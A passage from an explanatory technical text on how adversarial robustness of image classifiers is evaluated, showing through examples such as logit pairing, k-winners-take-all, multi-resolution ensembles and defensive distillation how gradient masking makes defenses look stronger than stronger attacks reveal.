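This helps when the network's own gradient is missing or wrong. The gradients of CLP and LSQ classifiers are accurate, but following them leads to low maxima, and following a good estimate leads to the same ones. The estimate can smooth out ripples narrower than $c$ but leaves wider bumps intact. With 8,192 samples at each of 200 steps, SPSA did better than default PGD on both classifiers and worse than a single run of tuned PGD. Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA from only one starting point, so their comparison with 10,000 PGD runs does not show what SPSA could achieve with restarts.

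The SPSA results also show that a common warning sign of masking, a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one, can be unreliable. SPSA beat default PGD on CLP and LSQ, but it also did so on every adversarially trained classifier in the table, because the default attack was weak. Once PGD was tuned, the sign disappeared for CLP and LSQ, even though a single PGD run still overestimated their robust accuracy by 25 and 34 points.

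Mosbach and colleagues published their models and, on the code page *evaluating logit pairing methods*, asked for attacks that could break them with less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced one that first adds vertical stripes to the image, then repeatedly proposes a change to a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. One run of 20,000 proposals reduced robust accuracy on MNIST to 6.1% for CLP and 2.6% for LSQ. Both figures are close to the results of 10,000 PGD runs, and the LSQ figure is lower. Two other attacks without gradients left at least 33% for both models, so the lack of gradients cannot explain Square Attack's success. A likelier reason is that each proposal can move pixel values from one edge of the box to the other, past any bumps in between.

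The same idea works with gradients. A signed gradient step of length $2\varepsilon$ moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to an edge of the box, wherever it was before, so PGD with this step jumps from corner to corner. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with this step length and adjusts it during the attack. At set intervals, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD with fixed steps on 32 of 43 models. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, on which a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ did best.

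Auto-PGD and the search with squares both belong to AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. AutoAttack has since become a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Cinà, Pintor and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that researchers often still compare attacks with unequal amounts of computation, so the need for such a standard remains.

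Results from a single attack setting also continued to support logit squeezing. Shafahi and colleagues reported that squeezing or label smoothing, combined with random noise in training, could replace adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their classifiers kept about 50% accuracy under multi-step attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. On MNIST, a squeezed classifier had 72.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD. The classifier of Mosbach and colleagues, with the same nominal penalty and noise, had a similar 70.6% under default PGD but only 5.0% under the stronger attack.

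### A distorted surface that held up

On MNIST, a classifier trained with ALP alone had a bumpy loss surface but was still robust. Mosbach and colleagues plotted its loss around eight test digits and found a local maximum at the original image. Small moves within the plotted plane lower the loss, so the image looks like a bad starting point for a gradient attack. Yet the classifier kept 88.9% accuracy under the same attack that broke CLP and LSQ. Two classifiers that combined ALP with adversarial training kept 85.7% and 89.9%.

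A classifier can have a bumpy loss surface and still be robust, because robustness depends on the highest loss in the box, not on how the loss varies below it. If the loss swings between 0.1 and 0.6 throughout the box, it has many local maxima, but the classifier is right everywhere because the loss never reaches 0.69. A loss that rises smoothly to 3 has no bumps, yet PGD finds an error within a few steps. Bumps in a loss plot are a reason to suspect that an attack stopped too early, but checking this requires a stronger attack. The plot doesn't show how high the loss is elsewhere in the box, and a random plane usually misses the few directions that lead to errors.

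Of the digits that survived one run of tuned PGD, restarting the attack from other points broke 86% for CLP and 87% for LSQ, but only 5% to 9% for the ALP and adversarially trained classifiers. Restarts have a similarly small effect on robust CIFAR-10 models. Mosbach tested one from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) with 1,000 restarts, which lowered its accuracy from about 57% to 52.9%.

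The training methods probably explain the difference. ALP computes an attack on every training image and penalizes the network if the attack changes the logits, so it is a form of adversarial training even when the classification loss includes no adversarial images. CLP and LSQ don't compute attacks during training.

It is less clear how much ALP adds to adversarial training. On MNIST under the strongest attack, ALP alone was 0.7 points better than 50% adversarial training and 0.9 points better than 100%. Adding ALP to 50% adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.7 points, the figure given in the paper's text, but adding it to 100% adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. With 1,000 test digits, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so most of these differences could be chance. Mosbach and colleagues also leave open whether the gains are real or come from a surface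 that is harder to attack. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) later found no benefit on CIFAR-10. Under 500-step PGD with a budget of about 8/255, an ALP classifier had 50.1% accuracy and a PGD-trained one had 51.6%.

How the surface looked did not predict robustness across data sets either. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with ALP alone had a surface that looked easy for a gradient attack to climb, and restarts lowered its accuracy by just one percentage point, from 11.7% to 10.7%. CIFAR-10 is a much harder task, so accuracies on the two data sets are not directly comparable, but the ALP classifier whose surface looked harder to climb made fewer errors under attack.

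ALP without adversarial training failed on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had released this model, which was trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the smaller data set. Under a ten-step targeted attack, it had the highest robust accuracy in the comparison, 31.8%, against 25.5% for a classifier trained only on adversarial images. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, the ALP model fell to 3.6% and the other to 16.3%. Combining ALP with 100% adversarial training gave 16.5%, which was 0.2 points higher than adversarial training alone, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points.

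Adversarial training can work on large photographs, despite the 3.9% for PGD training on ImageNet. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier that kept 39.2% accuracy under 2,000 steps of targeted PGD at the same budget of 16/255.

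## k-winners-take-all: a network made discontinuous on purpose

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) made the loss surface rough on purpose, whereas the bumps around the logit-paired classifiers were a side effect of training. They designed a network whose output jumps when the image changes slightly, so that its gradient would be of little use to an attacker, and plotted the resulting loss surface to explain why the defense works. In 2020 other researchers took the same roughness as a sign of gradient masking, and their attack reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero.

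### Keeping only the largest values

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, and an activation function such as ReLU changes the list before the next layer receives it. The k-winners-take-all function (k-WTA) keeps the $k$ largest numbers and replaces all the others with zero:

$$\phi_k(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

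Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues fix the share of values each layer keeps, which they call the sparsity ratio, $\gamma$. They rank all the values in a layer together. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values keeps the 6,553 largest of its 65,536 values.

A layer with four values and $k = 2$ is enough to produce a jump. Suppose the values are $3$, $2 - t$, $2 + t$ and $0.5$, where $t$ is the only input. The next layer multiplies them by 1, 2, −1 and 0 and adds the results to get the logit of the correct class. The only other class always has a logit of 3.

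| $t$ | Values after k-WTA | Logit of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 3, 2.001, 0, 0 | 3 + 2 × 2.001 = 7.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 3, 0, 2.001, 0 | 3 − 2.001 = 0.999 | 2.13 |

The second and third values swap places at $t = 0$, which changes the classifier's prediction from right to wrong. The gradient does not predict this change, since the slope of the loss at $t = -0.001$ is about 0.036, which would give a rise of 0.00007 over the same distance. ReLU would pass all four values because they are positive, so the logit would change by only 0.006.

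In general, when value $j$ replaces value $i$, both are equal to some number $h^*$ at the moment of the swap, and the input to the next activation function jumps by

$$(W_j - W_i)\,h^*$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights that the next layer applies to value $i$. In the example this is (−1 − 2) × 2 = −6. A smaller $\gamma$ raises the cut-off for survival, so $h^*$ is larger and so are the jumps.

A jump in one layer can also change the winners in the next. Xiao and colleagues proved that when a layer with random weights is wider, a smaller change to its input is enough to alter the set of winners. Lowering $\gamma$, by contrast, tends to spread the jumps further apart. The two effects may explain why accuracy under PGD rose as they lowered $\gamma$ to about 0.1, and why both that accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images dropped sharply below that value.

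The jumps hardly disturb training. A small update to the weights changes the winners for only a few images, and the training loss sums over many images, so it is largely smooth when plotted over the weights, even though the same network's loss is jagged when plotted over inputs.

### The plots as an explanation

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, k-WTA appeared to improve robust accuracy both with and without adversarial training. Robust accuracy here means the lowest accuracy across five attacks.

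| Training | Activation | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, $\gamma$ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, $\gamma$ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |

To explain these results, Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image along the gradient direction and a random direction. They sampled 2,500 points, using 50 values from −0.04 to 0.04 on each axis. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the surface was covered in spikes, while a ReLU network's was much smoother. The surface was smoother at larger values of $\gamma$. Adversarial training compressed the range of the loss, as it does in ReLU networks, but the surface stayed spiky. They concluded that the gradient is "hardly useful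 for adversarial searches" on such a surface, and that this is why the network resists gradient-based attacks.

Their stated aim was a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that misclassified inputs still exist but are harder to find. They argued that a smooth substitute, like the one Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding, would fail against k-WTA because an attacker would need one in every layer and the errors would accumulate across layers.

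In the comparison between values of $\gamma$, the network with the rougher surface also had the higher robust accuracy. This is consistent with both their explanation and gradient masking, since roughness that only stops the attack from finding errors would also raise the score. Choosing between the two explanations requires an attack that works despite the roughness.

Xiao and colleagues tried transferred attacks, found them weaker than direct attacks, and took this as evidence against masking. Some of their results, however, suggest masking. Attacks computed on a ReLU network left the ordinarily trained k-WTA network with 61.2% accuracy, while attacks computed on a second k-WTA network left it with 71.2%. The second k-WTA network was more similar to the target, so its attacks would be expected to do more damage. Its jagged loss surface probably weakened them as they were computed. For the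 adversarially trained k-WTA network, though, attacks from a second copy did the most damage of the transferred attacks, leaving it with 67.2% accuracy.

### A closer view of the surface

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose k-WTA because it takes gradient masking to an extreme. In their view, the rough surface in the original plots showed that small changes to the image destroy the information in the gradient, which explains why gradient attacks fail but is not evidence of robustness.

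They also found the original tests too weak to support the claim. The attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and two minimized the overall length of the perturbation even though the budget limited the change to each pixel. The lack of a graph of accuracy against budget size made masking harder to spot. Transferred attacks could not have settled whether the claim was true, because according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best typically succeed less than half the time and so cannot refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

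They first ran PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated strongly without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find misclassified inputs by chance. They then plotted the logit margin along a line through the image, in a random direction of plus and minus signs. The plot covered changes of at most 0.001 per pixel, about a quarter of one pixel level out of 255. Even over this distance, the margin stayed roughly constant on a series of plateaus, with a sudden jump between each one and the next. The gradient on each plateau was correct for that plateau but contained no information about the jumps at its edges.

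The two plots differ greatly in scale. Neighbouring points in the grid of Xiao and colleagues are about 0.0016 apart. If their directions also consisted of plus and minus ones, the entire line that Tramèr and colleagues plotted would fit between two of these points. The spikes in the original plots would then come from joining points on different plateaus, and the plateaus themselves would be invisible. The finer plot therefore made it clearer that an attack needed to measure the slope over a distance much wider than a plateau.

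### Averaging over nearby inputs

Suppose the loss depends on one input and its graph is a staircase with sloping steps, each 0.001 wide. The loss falls by 0.001 along each step and jumps up by 0.003 at its end. The slope is −1 wherever it exists, so a gradient attack moves in the wrong direction. But the loss rises by 0.002 from each step to the next, so the overall slope is 2. Estimating the slope from the losses at two points 0.02 apart gives exactly 2.

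With thousands of inputs, an attacker can replace the loss at each point by its average over random neighbours. If $u$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged loss is

$$\bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[L(\theta, x + u, y)\right]$$

The averaged loss has no jumps. When $x$ moves slightly, only a few of the neighbours cross the edge of a plateau, so the average changes gradually. Its gradient depends only on differences between losses, like the estimate in SPSA:

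$$\nabla \bar{L}(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[\left(L(\theta, x + u, y) - L(\theta, x - u, y)\right)u\right]$$

Averaging the network's own gradients at nearby points differs from using finite differences, which are differences between losses. On the staircase, the average gradient is −1 however many points it includes, because the staircase rises only at its jumps. Tramèr and colleagues describe their method as finite differences, but the formula in their appendix averages gradients. The approach resembles expectation over transformation, but it averages over neighbouring inputs rather than the model's random choices, because k-WTA is deterministic.

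The attack used 20,000 perturbations per step, with a standard deviation of 8/255, which equals the whole budget and is about 30 times the length of the line in the plot. It needs this many perturbations because each comparison measures the slope along only one random direction. If the averaged loss were linear, 10,000 pairs of points would give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the true gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, while 100 pairs would give only 0.18. Over 100 steps, the attack evaluates about two million nearby points per image.

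The attack worked on both of the networks they tested, which had $\gamma = 0.1$ and faced a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Claimed robust accuracy | Under the averaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 50.0% | 0.16% |

(The claimed figure for the second network is slightly lower than the 50.7% in the original paper.)

The SecML-Torch library's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* repeats the comparison on five images, using a k-WTA network. All five survived a version of PGD that returns the last point of its search. Three survived when the attack returned the best point it had found, and one survived an attack that averaged over 300 neighbours. Five images are too few to estimate accuracy, but the gap between the first two results shows that the choice of which point to return matters when the loss can drop again at any step. Pintor and colleagues describe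 returning the last point as a common flaw in attack code.

### Small-scale roughness and the rest of the box

Both teams were right that the network's gradient is a poor guide, but they disagreed about what follows from this. The plots alone could not settle the disagreement because, as with logit pairing, a rough slice doesn't show how high the loss is elsewhere in the box. In the close-up plot the margin stayed at around 7 to 8, so the classifier was right along the whole line despite the jumps. The line covered about 3% of the distance to the edge of the box, in a single random direction, and gave no sign of the errors that the attack later found.

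Roughness can add high points to the loss surface, but it cannot bring the highest loss in a region below that region's average. So if the average loss over some part of the box is above 2.3, at least one input there has a loss above 2.3, and a ten-class network misclassifies it. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the fluctuations in practice create errors where a smoother network would have been confidently right. This would also explain why their 400-step PGD attack found errors by chance.

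The compressed range of the loss after adversarial training was also an unreliable sign of robustness. It accompanies a real improvement in ReLU networks, but Xiao and colleagues saw the same compression in an adversarially trained k-WTA network, and a network of this type had only 0.16% accuracy under the averaging attack. The loss was low in the plotted slice but high at other points in the box.

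The original evaluation needed a direct attack to settle the question, one that used the network's outputs rather than its gradient at a single point and ran until it stopped improving. Because the surfaces are smoother at larger values of $\gamma$, an attacker could also try computing adversarial examples on a less sparse network and transferring them to the sparser one. Tramèr and colleagues leave this attack as an exercise for the reader. They also leave open whether k-WTA has a smooth approximation that would let ordinary gradient attacks succeed.

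Adding k-WTA made adversarial training less effective, since the comparable ReLU network had 43.6% robust accuracy in the original tests. That figure is also an upper bound, but adversarially trained ReLU networks usually lose only a few points under stronger attacks. k-WTA probably hurt because the eight-step PGD attack that Xiao and colleagues used in training relied on the same uninformative gradients as their test attacks. As a result, the network rarely trained on the inputs that would have exposed its errors.

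## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: separating a model's noise from its shape

A k-winners-take-all network always gives the same output for the same image, so every spike in its loss plot is part of the loss surface. When a classifier is randomized, some spikes may come from the randomness instead. A 2024 evaluation of one such defense separated the two sources of spikes by plotting the same plane three times.

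### Noisy copies, many layers and CrossMax

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defense that turns each 32 × 32 image into four copies with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then resizes them all to 32 × 32. Each copy gets random pixel noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The network receives the four copies together, as an input with 12 numbers per pixel instead of three. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 (the paper gives both figures), while an attack with a budget of 8/255 changes a pixel value by at most 0.031.

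The defense also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small linear classifier to each intermediate layer of a ResNet152, a standard image network. They had found that attacks on the final layer barely affect the earlier ones. If an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, most of the intermediate layers still classify it as a dog. To change the combined answer, an attacker must therefore fool many layers at once.

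Averaging the layers' logits would leave a weakness, because one layer with a very high logit for the wrong class could outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead combine the predictions with a method they call CrossMax. They based it on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. CrossMax has three steps:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
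2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median of the scores or, when the predictors are layers of one network, the third-highest score. The class with the highest result is the answer.

This made-up example has three layers, and an attack has fooled only the third. The correct class is cat, and step 3 uses the median.

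| Layer | Logits for cat, dog, ship | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, −1 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −3, −3 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 0, −2, −2 | 0, −2, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 12, 2 | −12, 0, −10 | −12, 0, −8 |

The mean logits are 2.3 for cat, 4.7 for dog and 0.7 for ship, so averaging wrongly predicts dog. The CrossMax scores are 0, −2 and −3, so CrossMax still predicts cat.

### The reported robustness

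Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with a version of AutoAttack designed for models that make random choices. An ensemble of three of their networks, without adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard had 73.7% and 42.7%. Adding a little FGSM training raised the ensemble's accuracy to 78.1% and 51.3%.

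Attacks on the defended networks also produced changes that people could recognize. With perturbations of up to 128/255, one attack divided a pear into two apples, and another turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw such images as supporting their hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere also checked for masked gradients in one CIFAR-100 model by replacing the last step of CrossMax, which took the second-highest score, with a mean. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, and the paper argued that accidental masking would have caused a larger drop. However, one would also expect a 19-point drop if the last step had been hiding some errors from the attack. Both versions kept the random noise, so the comparison could not reveal any masking that the noise caused.

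### Three plots of one plane

Zhang and colleagues posted their evaluation in November 2024, at first under the title *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They plotted the loss over the plane spanned by an adversarial direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. They did this in three ways: with the model's random choices redrawn at every point, with those choices held fixed, and with the loss averaged over many draws.

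To see how the plots differ, write the loss as $L(x; r)$, where $r$ stands for all the random choices, and split it into its average over those choices and a remainder:

$$L(x; r) = \bar{L}(x) + n(x; r)$$

Between neighbouring grid points $x$ and $x'$, the first plot changes by

$$\bar{L}(x') - \bar{L}(x) + n(x'; r') - n(x; r)$$

The two noise terms are independent, so they do not cancel. Suppose the average loss rises by 0.01 between the two points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise terms then typically differ by about 0.7, which hides the rise. Fixing the random choices makes $r'$ equal to $r$, and if the noise changes only slowly as the image moves, the two terms nearly cancel. Averaging over 100 new random choices at each point reduces the typical difference to 0.07, still seven times the rise. Reducing it to 0.01, the size of the rise, would take about 5,000 choices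 per point.

The first plot was very jagged, and fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother. The image, the weights and the plane were the same in both plots, so the difference comes from making new random choices at every point. Any remaining roughness is part of the loss surface for those particular choices. The evaluation's text mentions a local minimum that remained after the noise was removed, although the figure's caption calls the surface "smooth".

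An EoT attack can climb the averaged surface without computing it, because, as Athalye and colleagues note, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L(x; r)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(x; r)\right]$$

Averaging this defense's loss over its random choices probably does more than remove noise from the plot. Much of the randomness comes from adding noise to copies of the input and shifting them, so the average is also roughly an average over similar images. It can therefore smooth out bumps that exist for every single choice, while a plot with fixed choices keeps them.

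### Attacking with the randomness fixed

The same separation is useful in an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends first attacking a randomized defense with its randomness fixed. If that fails, the attack probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once the attack succeeds, the researcher can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate begins to fall.

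Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, fixed the random choices in three earlier defenses to measure how much of their robustness depended on randomness. Under PGD, two were about as robust as before, though one had to combine at least five noisy copies of each image. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. With a single noise pattern, its robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between three patterns brought it back to 88%. The researchers concluded that most of the robustness came from removing the noise, not from the randomness. The drop may also be partly due to the attack working better against fixed noise, in which case the original 88% was an overestimate.

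Randomness can even help an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, since a model without randomness would give the same answer every time. If the model classifies the image correctly with probability $p$ each time, the probability that it is right $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. An image that the model gets right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of being classified correctly in all of 100 attempts.

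### CrossMax also masks gradients

Randomness and CrossMax both hindered gradient attacks, although the smoother plot might suggest that only randomness did. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing CrossMax with a plain mean, computing an attack on the altered model and transferring it to the original. The transferred attack worked better than a direct one, even though it used a different model's gradients. The gradients through CrossMax had therefore kept the direct attack from finding some of the original model's errors.

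The three-layer example suggests how this can happen. As long as layers 1 and 2 both choose cat, step 1 sets their cat scores to exactly 0, and the final cat score is 0 however confident they are. An attack that makes both layers less confident is making progress, but the cat score's gradient is zero because the score does not change. The dog score, −2, depends only on layer 2, so making layer 1 less confident does not change it either.

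An attack can even raise the ship score by lowering layer 2's score for ship, because the ship score is layer 1's score after step 1 minus layer 2's, or −5 − (−2) = −3. A mean uses every layer's logits, so its gradient pushes all three layers away from cat at once.

None of this needs to look rough in a plot. When two layers swap places in the ranking, their scores are equal, so the CrossMax output changes slope but does not jump, unlike the output of a k-winners-take-all network. Zhang and colleagues also used an adversarial direction in their plots that an attack had already found. A smooth surface along that direction doesn't mean that the gradient at the original image would have led there.

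Averaging over random choices cannot correct CrossMax's gradient either, because the rule itself contains no randomness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) likewise explains that averaging reduces random variation but leaves a consistent error in direction. The newer defense it tests deliberately misdirects attackers who see only a model's output scores. This defense held up against EoT and one other adaptive attack, though the paper acknowledges that this does not prove the misdirection was the cause.

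### The unit test and the corrected results

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original evaluation could find known errors. They used a unit test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), which turns the defended model into a two-class classifier with at least one misclassified input within the budget for every test image. An adequate attack should nearly always find such an input, but the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed only 60% of the time.

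A low score on this test shows that the attack is too weak. In the 2022 study, the attack originally used to evaluate one defense scored 4%. Handling some of the network's layers correctly and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100%. A high score is weaker evidence that an attack is strong enough, since some inadequate attacks in that study also passed.

Zhang and colleagues built a stronger attack by combining standard techniques, including EoT and transfer from the version that uses a mean. They tested it on 100 images in ten runs. The table compares their results with those reported in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", all for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

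| Evaluation | Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | Three networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack | Demonstration version | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best attack | Demonstration version | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort, own attack | Larger version using 54 layers | – | Over 20% |

The drops of 51 and 34 points are far larger than the standard error, which with 100 images is about five points for the AutoAttack results and three for the best attack. The drops also count against the idea that attacks which look meaningful to people are a sign of robustness.

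The first version of the evaluation reported robust accuracy close to zero, but its attack exceeded the allowed perturbation of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each treating the previous round's output as the original image. PGD kept every change within 8/255 of that new starting point, so the total change could grow with each round. Fort measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and 20 rounds could reach 160/255. Comparing the final images with the originals would have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and the table shows their corrected results.

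In the January 2025 note, Fort also defends the method and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger model than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked. This does not contradict the 13.6%, because both the model and the attack were different. The new figure is still far below the 48.2% originally claimed.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as model failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, audience members chose labels for two attacked images from a short list and mostly agreed with the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. If this were common, standard tests would underestimate good models, but two images and a short list of labels can't show how common it is.

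### Rough surfaces that remain after averaging

In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) studied four other randomized defenses, PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA, which add learned noise inside the network. They plotted the loss around a CIFAR-10 image along the signed gradient and a second direction, up to 8/255 each way. The surface was smooth for an undefended network but rough for the four defenses. According to Eustratiadis and colleagues, the defenses' surfaces are rough even when an attacker averages over the noise with EoT.

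They point out that EoT improves the estimate of the gradient at one image but gives no information about the gradient a short distance away. Their attack, WT-PGD, therefore averages over nearby images as well as over random choices:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(x + \eta_i;\, r_j)$$

The $\eta_i$ are random perturbations of the image and the $r_j$ are random choices of the model. (The name comes from the Weierstrass transform, which smooths a function by averaging it with normally distributed weights.) With 16 of each, every step takes 256 gradients. The perturbations had a standard deviation of 0.05 on normalized images, which is roughly 3/255 in ordinary pixel values. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 after ten steps:

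| Averaging over | PNI | L2P | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| 16 random choices | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| 16 nearby images | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of averaging solve different problems and work best together. The results fit this explanation, but the combined attack also used 256 gradients, 16 times as many as either kind alone. They tried up to 32 samples of a single kind, still far fewer than the combined attack used, and neither kind matched the combination.

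It is also unclear how much of the plotted roughness was leftover noise. Averaging over 16 random choices, the number used in the attacks, reduces noise only by a factor of four. The figures compare each surface before and after smoothing over nearby images, which would make almost any rough surface look smoother, whether the roughness came from noise or from the model itself. A plot with the random choices fixed, like the one Zhang and colleagues drew, would have helped to separate the two.

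Longer attacks weakened some of these defenses more than smoothing did. For L2P, increasing ordinary PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered robust accuracy from 56.1% to 20.5%, and smoothing lowered it by only another 2.3 points. But for WCA, the extra steps lowered robust accuracy only from 61.7% to 58.6%, and smoothing lowered it by another 21 points.

A fifth defense, Anti-Adversaries, had a rough loss surface without any randomness. It adds a layer that changes each image to make the network more confident in its current answer. With 100 steps, smoothing lowered its robust accuracy from 43.6% to 25.9%, which is probably still an overestimate. Eustratiadis and colleagues note that any attack that fools the network without the layer also fools it with the layer. An attacker who knows the design can therefore remove the layer, attack the plain network and use the result against the defended one.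 If the plain network had only ordinary training, PGD would probably fool it on nearly every image.

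## Flat regions caused by saturated outputs

A very confident classifier has a flat loss surface whether or not it is robust. The flatness looks reassuring because no small change to the image seems to raise the loss, whereas a rough surface, like those around k-winners-take-all networks, at least gives a reader reason for suspicion.

### How confidence flattens the loss

With two classes and a logit margin of $m$, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, so its gradient with respect to the margin has size

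$$\left|\frac{dL}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

The loss and the gradient both shrink exponentially as the margin grows:

| Margin | Loss | Gradient size | In 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | Neither is zero |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | The loss usually becomes zero |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | Both become zero |

The loss reaches zero first because programs usually compute it by adding $e^{-m}$ to 1. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the sum is exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. The gradient stays nonzero at larger margins because 32-bit arithmetic can store very small numbers when they are not added to 1. It keeps full precision down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a margin of 87. Below that, some hardware stores less precise values until the margin reaches about 104, and some rounds straight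 to zero.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so a tiny gradient can work as well as a large one. The loss plot looks flat at margins of both 20 and 110. A signed-gradient attack may still succeed at a margin of 20, but at 110 it cannot change the input because the computed gradient is zero.

Even at a logit gap of 20, rounding damages the gradient. An attack should raise the wrong class's logit and lower the correct class's logit with equal weight. The weight on the correct class's logit is $1 - p_y$. When $p_y$ rounds to 1, this weight becomes zero and the attack ignores that logit.

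### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), was an early defense that seemed to work because of this effect. It trains two networks with the same architecture. The first learns from ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities at the same temperature. In use, the second network runs with $T = 1$.

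Defensive distillation cut the success rate of one attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%, and it shrank gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that it also cut the success rate of FGSM from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at a temperature of 100.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed why the attacks had failed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The division is removed after training, so a margin between logits that was effectively 1.1 during training becomes 110.

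Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. This doesn't change the classifier's answers, because the highest logit stays the highest. With two smaller changes to the attack, they made the distilled network assign 96.4% of digits to a wrong class they had chosen, altering 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, with 45 pixels altered. They had tuned the attack for the distilled network, so the comparison does not show that distillation made the network weaker, but it gives no sign that distillation protected it.

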